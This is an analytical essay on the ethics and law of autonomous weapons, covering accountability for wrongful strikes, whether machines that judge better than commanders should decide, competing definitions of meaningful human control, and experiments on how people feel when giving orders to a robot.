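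Suppose the army responds to the deaths in the van by giving a sergeant a screen and an abort button. The screen shows him each target six seconds before the drone strikes, but he needs about ten to tell a carpet from a launch tube. When the next family dies, the log will show that he had the picture in front of him and didn't press the button, even though he had too little time to control the strike. The blame belongs with whoever decided that six seconds was enough, if that person knew or should have known how long the task takes.

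Criminal law could make the sergeant's position worse. Bo and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing a war crime, and that the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. If states close the accountability gap by punishing people who do not intervene, the sergeant will be the easiest person to convict.

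Sparrow foresaw this problem and concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Armies can make this choice less stark by separating the consequences that require fault from those that don't. The captain of the USS *Fitzgerald* lost his command over a collision that happened while he slept. That was hard on him, but people who accept command know that they may lose it over something they did not do. Prison, however, should depend on what the officer knew and could have changed.

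Even dismissing the sergeant can do harm if the inquiry stops there, because his replacement would face the same six-second limit and the sensor would still misidentify carpets as rockets.

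## If a machine judged better than a commander, should it decide?

Suppose the army fixes the sensor that mistakes carpets for rockets and keeps improving the system until it makes fewer unlawful strikes than officers do. No matter who is responsible for its remaining mistakes, a commander must still decide whether to let it choose targets. Would that be wrong, permissible, or obligatory?

Suppose the army tests the system on the files of 1,000 proposed strikes. A careful review has found 900 of them lawful and 100 unlawful. A group of experienced officers approves 30 of the unlawful strikes, while the system approves 10. The group and the system each reject 45 of the lawful ones.

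Many objections to autonomous weapons do not apply to a machine with better judgment than a commander. According to *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post about their paper, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complain that the usual objections concern shortcomings in the technology, which engineers may eventually fix.

### Why a commander might have to use it

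The commander must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If she leaves the decisions to her officers rather than the machine, she can expect 20 more unlawful strikes per 1,000 proposals. She would need a good reason to accept these strikes, and a general preference for human decisions would probably not satisfy the people being bombed.

She also owes protection to her own troops. In 2010 Strawser proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger if a safer method would work as well. He concluded that an army fighting a just war must replace crewed aircraft with drones wherever it would lose no significant capability. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones merely continue a long history of moving warriors farther from their enemies. But other reasons can override the principle,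 and Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to.

The philosopher Erich Riesen disagrees with him in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Riesen extends the principle to moral and psychological risk. Soldiers who kill may suffer guilt, depression or post-traumatic stress, and those who kill the wrong people may deserve blame. He thinks armies would have strong reasons to use an autonomous weapon as soon as it followed the laws of war as reliably as the average remotely piloted system.

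Riesen compares two ways of deciding whether to bomb a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either a lone commander decides, or a panel of eleven people votes. He prefers the panel even if both would judge equally well, because he thinks guilt is worse when one person bears all of it. This is a reason to share a hard decision among people. But all eleven members think about the civilians, so the example does not show that an army may stop asking anyone to think about them.

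His other argument is that nobody dies when the enemy destroys a machine, so an army can have it hold fire until the target is certain, or use non-lethal force. He admits this is equally true of remotely piloted machines. A drone pilot in Nevada is already far from the fighting, so taking the decision away from her would hardly make her safer. Strawser's principle matters more for operators within range of enemy drones, or where jamming would cut the radio link and the army would otherwise have to send a patrol.

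In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though not perfectly. They need not protect themselves or feel fear or anger, and they can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 per cent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports Arkin and holds that a machine only has to do better than the average soldier.

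The survey is good evidence about troops who meet civilians face to face, but weaker evidence about commanders, who usually approve strikes from a headquarters. Nobody in the bus case was frightened or angry. A more relevant point is Arkin's about "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks it helped cause the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The officers who watched the white car in Kabul for hours may have made the same kind of mistake. A machine need not have this weakness, though it might copy it if it learned from the past decisions of stressed officers.

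The brigade could require both the system and an officer to approve each strike, so none of this shows that the system should decide alone. If their mistakes were independent, only 3 of the 100 unlawful strikes would go ahead. Even if the officers made every mistake that the system makes, the number would be 10, the same as with the system alone. This assumes that the officers judge as carefully as before. Requiring both approvals would also lead the brigade to reject about 88 lawful strikes instead of 45, and some of those targets might go on to kill its soldiers. The duty to spare civilians is therefore a reason to use the system, but it is a reason to let the system decide alone only when a second judgement would take too long, as with an incoming missile, or would let too many threats through.

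The totals may also not show who bears the risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) base their defence of autonomous weapons on more than the number of lives they save. They hold that the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. Suppose the officers' 30 mistakes would have been spread across a district, while the system's 10 all hit one village where people drive an unusual kind of lorry. The villagers could reasonably object, even though fewer people would die overall.

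### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that better technology could not remove, and argued that it matters why someone kills. A racist might join the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but shoot only lawful targets in a just war. Most of us would be uneasy about deploying him, even with a perfect record. A machine has no racist motives, but the three philosophers think it doesn't act for reasons at all, because that requires something like beliefs and desires. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if machines did much better than soldiers.

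The example may show only that bad reasons are objectionable. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (Young, 2022) argues that machines that cannot act for the wrong reasons are preferable to real soldiers, who will probably act for the right ones but may not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (James Simpson, 2024) calls the original argument unsound. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who made that argument, have since acknowledged the difficulty. Their paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, says that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers acted from evil motives, it would be a reason to welcome machines.

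Artillery shells have no reasons either, but the gunners who fire them do, as do soldiers who lay mines. According to the original argument, the problem begins when the weapon itself chooses whom to kill. The objection therefore applies to a landmine that can recognise a child and not go off, but not to one that blows up whoever steps on it. Those who made the argument accept this odd consequence, though they would still count the first mine's better record in its favour.

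### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues offer another objection, which starts with why soldiers may kill one another. They consider volunteers who serve reasonably just states. They argue that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign armies that protect their own people. These soldiers therefore give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gain permission to attack them in return. Skerker and colleagues call this unwritten arrangement the martial contract.

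They argue that soldiers can give this permission only to someone capable of having duties, who must understand what a life is worth to the one living it. They think this understanding requires having a life of one's own and knowing that it will end, so a machine does not qualify. A commander also cannot pass her own permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's private papers may not send them to another firm. She therefore wrongs the enemy soldiers the machine kills, even if they are all lawful targets.

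Artillery and missiles pass this test. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people he kills, but he makes the targeting decision and can feel its weight. On the paper's view, an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is also just a tool, so landmines and the munition that hit the bus would presumably count as tools too. The contract would then forbid the system that makes 10 mistakes but permit the crude munition, which is hard to explain to people who have to drive through the valley.

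A critic might say that any system good enough to follow the laws of war must be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could give it permission to attack them. The paper's reply is that there are different kinds of mistakes. Taking a camera for a gun is an empirical mistake, reacting too slowly is a practical one, and weighing lives wrongly is a moral one. A machine could outperform soldiers by making far fewer empirical and practical mistakes, without understanding morality at all. This is a good reply, because the system in the example may owe its whole advantage to reading images better than officers do.

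It is less clear that soldiers would refuse to be targeted in this way. Since nobody signed the contract, its terms depend on what soldiers on both sides would have reason to accept. A soldier who might one day need to surrender could prefer to face a machine that reliably recognises a white flag rather than a frightened nineteen-year-old who may not. He would be giving permission to the enemy commander, who can have duties, rather than to the machine. The paper answers that a commander who deploys such a machine does not herself target anyone. But if the ICRC is right that her attack begins when she activates the weapon, she has targeted everyone it may strike, though only as people who fit a description.

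### Dignity and people nobody has seen

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised a related objection as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. He thought that if it was, no level of technical competence could justify it. He later argued that letting machines make this decision violates human dignity, because a machine treats the people it targets as data, nobody considers whether they have to die, and they cannot appeal to anyone's mercy.

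This objection, like Asaro's demand for a human judgement in every case, would also count against artillery and many missiles, because soldiers in a shelled trench cannot appeal for mercy either.

States banned anti-personnel mines largely because the mines kept killing and maiming farmers and children long after wars had ended. That is a complaint about performance, so the ban supports Heyns less than it seems to, even though mines kill people whom nobody has judged. The 1997 treaty covers mines that the victim sets off but not those that a watching soldier detonates. This distinction fits Heyns's view, but it also fits the simpler view that a watching soldier can avoid killing a child.

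Robert Sparrow, who made the argument about accountability, takes an intermediate position in *Robots and Respect*. He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still thinks there is something wrong with such targeting. He argues that fighting justly requires a relationship with the people one attacks, in which one acknowledges what makes them legitimate targets. Skerker and colleagues doubt that this requirement rules machines out, since a good enough system could attack only armed soldiers and so respond to their choice to become soldiers.

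The objection that mach killing violates human dignity does not apply when a machine shoots down a missile or destroys an empty vehicle. It is more persuasive when a system selects individual people because of patterns in their phone records, since they may have no idea what they did to be selected. Making the system more accurate would not fully resolve that problem.

### Killing in the public's name

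The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel are concerned with the citizens on whose behalf an army kills. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), they argue that private parties cannot execute certain decisions of the state, and they apply this to private prisons and mercenaries. However well a mercenary behaves, and even if he does exactly what the state ordered, the act remains his own, so it cannot serve the public purpose that was supposed to justify the killing.

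Dorfman and Harel argue that any order leaves room for discretion. They think officials fill the gaps by deferring to a practice that they share with other officials and that politicians can redirect, whereas a contractor relies on his own point of view. Volokh (2026) explains this argument in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a critical review of their later book. Dorfman and Harel limit the argument to wars fought for a legitimate interest of the state, such as self-defence, and exclude humanitarian interventions.

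In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel also extend their theory to AI, though not specifically to weapons. They argue that a decision made in the public's name must be transparent, open to participation and open to challenge. They think algorithms often fail these conditions, for structural reasons that will remain as the technology matures. If war must be public and algorithms cannot make public decisions, it seems to follow that a state cannot fight through machines that choose its targets, though this is an inference from their work. This would not rule out artillery, because gunners are officials and a shell makes no decisions.

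The inference is weak because soldiers' decisions do not meet the three conditions either. Nobody debates a sergeant's shot in public, and armies keep their target lists secret. Perhaps the conditions apply to the practice as a whole rather than to each shot. But then a machine might do better than a sergeant, since a parliament could debate a written target profile and a court could examine it. Volokh makes a similar point about contractors. He says critics of privatisation should imagine a clever advocate who will write the missing safeguards into the next contract. He also doubts that officials can speak in the name of millions of people who disagree with one another.

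MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view to Dorfman and Harel. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require states to automate it, including, by implication, the law of war. The idea has some appeal, because an officer may be more careful with the lives of people who resemble her, whereas a machine could apply the same rule to everyone, though that rule could be a bad one.

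### Officers who no longer decide

Giving these decisions to a machine would probably also make officers worse at them. People learn to weigh civilian lives partly by doing it, with other officers to correct them, and an officer who once judged fifty strikes a year might now judge only two. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 similarly had little practice at flying by hand. If the army repeated its test five years later, the officers might approve 40 of the unlawful strikes instead of 30, and the case for the machine would look stronger even though the machine had not improved. The army would still need officers who could judge strikes well when the system broke down or a new kind of situation arose.

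*Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that people who lean on algorithms as a "moral crutch" become weaker moral agents. Alexander, a US Navy officer, is more concerned about those who go on caring. He thinks that soldiers may become "enmeshed" with their machines and feel responsible for what the machines do, whereas other writers expect autonomous weapons either to shield soldiers from the trauma of killing or to numb them to it.

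Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held something like funerals for some of them, and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. Alexander also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't. An operator whose weapon kills the wrong people may feel the same way and could suffer moral injury, which is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong.

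This is mostly theory, as Alexander acknowledges, because the nearest evidence comes from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. Drone pilots decide to fire and often watch the result, so the finding may not apply to a commander who does neither. But it suggests that physical safety alone does not protect people from psychological harm, so Riesen cannot assume that autonomous weapons will.

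Alexander wants the people who use these weapons to have more training in ethics and moral decision-making. Training would probably help, but mistakes in a classroom exercise don't kill anyone. An army could also have its officers judge some real cases themselves before they see the system's answer. This would keep them in practice and show whether the system still judged better than they did.

### What better performance can settle

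| Argument | Does it depend on how well the machine performs? | What it implies for artillery, mines and missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing civilians | Yes | Use whichever weapon harms civilians least |
| Avoiding needless risk to troops | Yes | Use whichever weapon keeps soldiers safest and still does the job |
| Freedom from fear and anger | Yes | No advantage, because the people who use them can still be afraid or angry |
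| Right reasons | No, though better performance may outweigh it | Acceptable, because the people who use them have reasons |
| Martial contract | No | Acceptable as tools |
| Dignity | No | Hard to accept when nobody has considered the victims |
| Acts of state | No | Acceptable if officials use them |
| Officers' skill and character | Partly, because the harm is worse if the machine may fail | Less of a worry while officers still choose the targets |

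The test of 1,000 files relied on reviewers being able to tell which strikes were unlawful. They can fairly easily judge whether a vehicle was a troop carrier or a bus, but whether four civilian deaths were too many is much harder to judge, because the only standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided. A system might agree with a panel of good commanders more consistently than any one officer does, but nobody could show that it had weighed lives correctly in a case the whole panel got wrong. The claim that a machine judges better is therefore more convincing for verifying targets, which a commander can already delegate, than for proportionality.

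If the system is better at telling buses from troop carriers, the commander is probably obliged to use it and would be wrong to ignore its warning. Whether she should let it decide alone depends partly on how many more unlawful strikes would occur with an officer involved. If there were one more in every 1,000 proposals, concern for dignity or for the public character of war might justify keeping the officer. If there were 20 more, she would have to tell the victims' families that the machine would not have approved the strikes that killed their relatives, but the army had wanted a person to decide.

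## What is meaningful human control, and does it keep the duty with the commander?

An army that wants a person to decide must specify what that person has to know and be able to do, because an officer who clicks "approve" without looking has hardly made a decision. This standard is usually called meaningful human control. If present machines cannot owe duties, the commander keeps hers however little control she has. But she can lose so much control that she cannot judge an attack herself, or that it would be unfair to hold her accountable for the result. Rival definitions of meaningful human control differ in how well they protect her ability to judge and the fairness of holding her accountable.

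### "Over individual attacks"

In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system could apply the law's principles properly.

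A month later, the campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. The group asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh consideration.

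In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made an early attempt to define the phrase. They proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. They also required proper design, testing and training, which gives part of the control to people who may never see the battlefield.

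Many people who took up the phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that this left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. The brigade commander controlled the munition as a weapon system, since she decided where and for how long it would fly, but she had no control over the strike on the bus.

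### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On that theory, whatever produces the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so he fails the first condition. A woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets the second, because she chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. The paper extends the theory by treating a weapon and the people who use it as one decision-making system.

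Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, a system that meets the condition would have detected children at the target if any had been there, and would have detected none if there had been none.

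A system can give good results by relying on the wrong features, and fail when they mislead it. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The munition in the valley failed for a similar reason, because it tracked heat and outline while the commander cared about whether the vehicle was military.

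The system also has to adjust when people's reasons change. If a commander decides to spare a kind of target she would have attacked yesterday, the system has to spare it too. The reasons don't have to be good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the attack is under meaningful human control and that she is guilty of it.

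The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what its effects may be, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to his choice to drink knowing that he would drive.

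The condition requires a single person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so a group whose members each understand only one of these does not meet it. For example, the programmers might know a weapon's limits but think that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody supervises the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. They cite a list of what a general would have to consider, written by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor. It includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether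 the staff could switch the weapon off at once.

Their account ensures that somebody can answer for an attack, but not that the commander judges it. An engineer who understood the weapon and accepted the blame could satisfy the tracing condition even if the commander knew almost nothing.

### A ship's gun and a queue of targets

Suppose a missile is flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second towards a warship far out at sea. The ship's defence gun can hit the missile from 1,500 metres away, which leaves five seconds to shoot it down. The captain has therefore already set the gun to fire automatically, without anyone approving the shots, at anything low, fast and heading for the ship.

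The gun meets both conditions. The captain wants it to destroy whatever is about to hit the ship and nothing else. If the object had been an airliner at 10,000 metres or a rescue helicopter, the gun would not have fired. If he hears that a friendly jet is coming in low, he can switch the gun off, so its behaviour also changes when his reasons do. He has trained with it, knows what it could mistake for a missile, and knows he would have to answer for shooting down a friendly aircraft. The same gun would fail the tracking condition if he left it on automatic beside an airfield where friendly jets regularly flew low towards the ship.

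The gun may even satisfy the original 2013 definition, because the captain takes a positive action when he switches it on, and a single attack can include several missiles. Article 36 discussed such guns and noted that the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling when and where it works. It complained that British doctrine did not explain how to set those limits.

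Now suppose an officer on land spends a twelve-hour shift approving strikes on buildings that a program has identified as ammunition stores. The program sends him 600, which gives him 72 seconds for each. He sees a photograph of the roof, a score out of 100 and a button. The program looks for buildings where lorries come and go before dawn, so it could mistake a large bakery loading its vans for an ammunition store.

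If one of the buildings were a bakery, the program would probably still suggest it, and the officer would approve it because he can see only the roof. The program and the officer together therefore fail the tracking condition. They also fail to follow the commander's reasons. If she ordered her staff to spare any building where civilians were queuing for food, the officer could not obey, because he has only an old photograph of the roof.

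Nobody meets the tracing condition either. The engineer who built the program knows about the bakeries but assumes the officer checks for them. The officer knows he will be blamed for a bad strike, but he thinks a score of 96 means a 96 per cent chance of finding ammunition. The score only measures how well the traffic fits a pattern. The commander is reassured because she has read that a human approves every target.

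None of the 600 strikes is under meaningful human control, even though a person has approved them all. Article 36 (2015) had this danger in mind when it wrote that control must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. The army could probably meet both conditions by sending the officer 60 buildings instead of 600, giving him video of what the lorries carry, and telling him about the bakeries.

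### Control as what a commander needs

Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, puts the commander at the centre of the definition. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet her responsibilities. She does not control each pull of a soldier's trigger. She controls the operation as a whole, through training, rules of engagement, limits on time and place, and investigations. An autonomous weapon should therefore let her do three things:

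- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to her troops;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- find out why it did something unexpected.

In his example, a weapon hunts tanks along main roads and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could limit it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Helicopters might endanger fewer civilians, but she could save hers for the towns, where the pilots' judgement is most useful. Closer to the towns, she might need a digital list of places that the weapon may not strike, or a person to supervise it. If the enemy might jam the link to that person, she must be able to set the weapon beforehand to either stop or carry on when the link fails.

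This proposal does more than tracing to keep answerability in the chain of command. If a commander relied on a wrong estimate of the weapon's reliability, Miller wants investigators to ask whether her superiors trained her properly and whether she should have known better. If the software is too opaque for anyone to find out why it failed, he thinks commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

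Miller argues that a failure can be truly unforeseeable only the first time, but this overlooks later failures with unrelated causes. A weapon that mistook a bus for a tank in June might mistake a combine harvester for one in August for a different reason. Miller also relies on the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, which Spadaro and others doubt can apply to machines. Even if it can't, his three requirements are useful because a commander needs all of them to plan an attack carefully.

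The proposal is less helpful about judgement. Miller asks the commander to judge the operation rather than each strike, but he does not say how large or long an operation she can judge at once. If control means whatever she needs in order to do her duty, we first have to know what her duty requires her to judge, and lawyers disagree about that.

### Decisions signed in advance

The captain of the ship made his decision before the missile arrived. Devitt proposes that commanders do this formally, in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer decide.

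Before an operation, the commander would work through possible situations in a simulator with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as one that defends against cyberattacks, and speed up that of a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that they could follow its behaviour. The resulting document would describe the weapon, the conditions and missions it is approved for, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the weapon must keep. It would also make the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour she authorised.

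A directive for the munition could have allowed launch only if the valley road was closed, and required someone to confirm the closure that morning. The planners might also have considered what would make a driver ignore the closure, such as a crater on the main road.

Devitt admits that plenty of evidence shows care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee the choices their doctors will face, but replies that an autonomous system can be limited to a few functions and will not depart from the agreement. That answers only part of the worry. The munition kept to its instructions, but the traffic changed, and obedience does not help when the instructions no longer fit the situation. Directives are therefore much safer for the gun at sea than for a long search over farmland.

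A signed directive makes it clear who answers for an attack, if the commander had the relevant facts. Devitt argues that a commander whose staff gave her partial information to suit their own agenda would not be morally responsible. The directive can also preserve her judgement, because she has time to think and can question experts. But Devitt leaves open whether the person who prepares the directive will also command the operation. If a specialist signs it at headquarters and a brigade commander uses it six months later, the specialist has made most of the judgement. The brigade commander would still have to judge whether the directive fits the circumstances of the attack.

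### Vague, already spread out, or without a purpose

The United States objects that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague. Miller quotes an American delegate who told a UN meeting in 2019 that it "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". The delegate preferred to ask whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The complaint is fair as applied to diplomats' use of the phrase, since some states take it to mean control over every action of a weapon and others much less. But American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". The phrase also has American defenders. For example, *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), written by an army officer, argues for meaningful human control of AI by the Department of Defense.

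Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, objects that abstract ideas about human supervision are of little use if they ignore military practice. Control is already spread across the whole targeting process, through standing procedures, limits on deployment and rules about targets. For example, a pilot might drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that planners chose the day before, and may know less about the target than anyone else involved.

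This is a good reason not to look for control only at the moment of firing, but it doesn't justify every such process. Control can be divided among several people without any of them judging the attack as a whole, as happened with the 600 buildings. The engineer, the officer and the commander each had part of the control, and only the commander had the authority to make the other two talk to each other.

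The philosopher Jovana Davidovic doubts that a human in the loop always serves a purpose. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), she argues that some systems, such as a ship's defences, may work worse with one, and that engineers can unintentionally make human oversight an illusion. Suppose the staff testing a targeting system keep rejecting correct identifications because they mistake something near the target for a school bus. The engineers remove that object from the display, the staff agree with the system more often, and the results improve. The army still has a human in the loop, but it has adjusted the display until the human agrees, and the operator might not see a real bus when one appears.

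Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target on good evidence and describing a set of targets on equally good evidence, then letting a machine find them. This argument depends on the evidence being equally good. It may hold for a base defence system that can reliably detect an enemy uniform and a rocket launcher, but not for the brigade commander, who had no evidence about the bus when she drew the box.

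In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Davidovic distinguishes five purposes that human control might serve and argues that they require different arrangements. The last column applies each purpose to the officer with the 600 buildings.

| Purpose | Where a person is needed | What this means for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show that a person reduces mistakes | Keep the officer only if he prevents strikes on bakeries |
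| Responsibility | At any clearly assigned point, with enough information to form a justified belief | Name someone who knows what the score measures |
| Dignity | At the last step before the killing | Give the officer time to consider who is in each building |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected, who must be able to understand and challenge decisions | Almost impossible to arrange during a war |
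| Trust in the institution | Wherever the public will find it reassuring | The button may be enough |

Davidovic does not say whether the last purpose is a good one, but the queue probably serves it better than the others. Her objection shows that an army must say what the officer is for before it can tell whether he is doing any good. It does not show that human control is pointless. For a commander's duties, the first two purposes matter most, and they can require different people. A test engineer might do more for safety than anyone in the brigade, while the commander remains the right person to answer for the attack.

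### Extending a decision or handing it over

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, wants to keep the standard but broaden it. He argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks amounts to a ban that would rule out even anti-missile systems, which hardly anyone objects to. He cares that people set the rules the weapon follows, by choosing its sensors, its targets, and the time and place of its use. If a weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it into farmland only at night.

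Wood also rejects the tracking condition, at least for the weapon itself. A thermostat cannot detect that a sick colleague is coming to visit and needs a warm office. If its owner forgets to turn up the heating, he neglects his colleague but still controls the thermostat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that their condition applies to the owner and the thermostat together, and that the pair failed to respond to the colleague's illness. The two sides may just disagree about how much "control" should include.

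Himmelreich asked whether the commander controls a particular strike, while Wood requires only that she control the weapon and the risks she takes with it. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. That is a sound basis for blaming the shooter, but it means that a commander can have meaningful human control, and answer for everything that follows, without having judged the attack properly. Wood accepts that control alone does not make an attack permissible.

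Wood brings judgement back in by distinguishing systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. A weapon extends the commander's will only if she knows how to use it and can reasonably foresee what it will do. The captain who sets the gun to automatic has decided what it should destroy, and the gun carries out that decision. The officer with the queue has offloaded his will, because the program's selection comes first and he goes along with it. Wood therefore thinks that decision-support systems can be a greater moral hazard than autonomous weapons. He allows that better design and training could make decision-support systems help a person's own judgement.

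Wood considers the objection that somebody senior chose the program, told it what to look for and assigned the officer to it, which seems no different from setting the limits of an autonomous weapon. He replies that someone who launches a weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas someone who receives recommendations starts from the machine's answer. That is true of the officer, but the objection was about his superior. The commander who set up the queue could have found out about the bakeries and decided how many buildings one person can check in a night. If she settled on 600, she made the most important decision and should answer for it before he does.

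## How do people in command behave when they rely on machines?

The officer who has a queue of 600 buildings and habitually goes along with the program is imaginary. Real people may be more careful than he is, or less. Psychologists have tested how students and officer cadets behave when they give orders to a robot, take advice from an algorithm or leave a task to one. Journalists and official investigators have looked into how soldiers used such systems in war. Hardly any of the experiments involved serving commanders, so we need to be careful when applying their results to command.

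### Giving orders to a person or a robot

A commander who orders harm may feel less like its author than someone who inflicts it directly. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested this with 36 young women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In some rounds the agent decided whether to give the shock while the commander watched. In others the commander decided, the agent had to obey, and both earned the money.

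The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of what happens. They did so indirectly, because people know what they ought to say about responsibility. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the participants guessed the delay. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they caused the tone by a voluntary movement. Agents who chose freely guessed 437 milliseconds on average, and agents under orders guessed 487. Commanders guessed 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when they ordered a shock than when they watched somebody else decide to give one.

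Yet the same women rated their responsibility as commanders at 81.5 per cent, not reliably lower than the 89 per cent they reported as free agents. The researchers suggest that they may have said what they thought a commander should say. But the guessing task may also mostly measure whether a participant moved her own finger, and the commanders only spoke. The number of shocks doesn't settle the matter, because participants ordered slightly more as commanders than they gave as free agents (about 32 against 29 out of 60), while a second experiment with 33 other women found the reverse (31 against 36).

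In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues replaced the human agent with a robot in some rounds. In the larger of their two studies, 48 people commanded a person, commanded a robot, or passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. In the last condition, the experimenter called for 30 shocks.

| Participant's role | Average shocks ordered, out of 60 | Responsibility felt |
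|---|---|---|
| Commanding a person | 22.5 | 75.6% |
| Commanding a robot | 22.6 | 86.2% |
| Passing on orders to a person | 27.5 | 55.8% |

People felt more responsible when only a machine stood between them and the victim, but they did not treat the victim more gently. The indirect measure of agency did not differ between the three roles. Ten of the 48 people refused, as intermediaries, to pass on some of the orders to give a shock.

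The robot only pressed whichever button the participant had chosen, so it was more like a howitzer than like the munition that picked out the bus. The study therefore gives some reason to think commanders will feel responsible for what a tool does when it only carries out their choices, but it doesn't show how they would feel about a weapon that selects its own targets.

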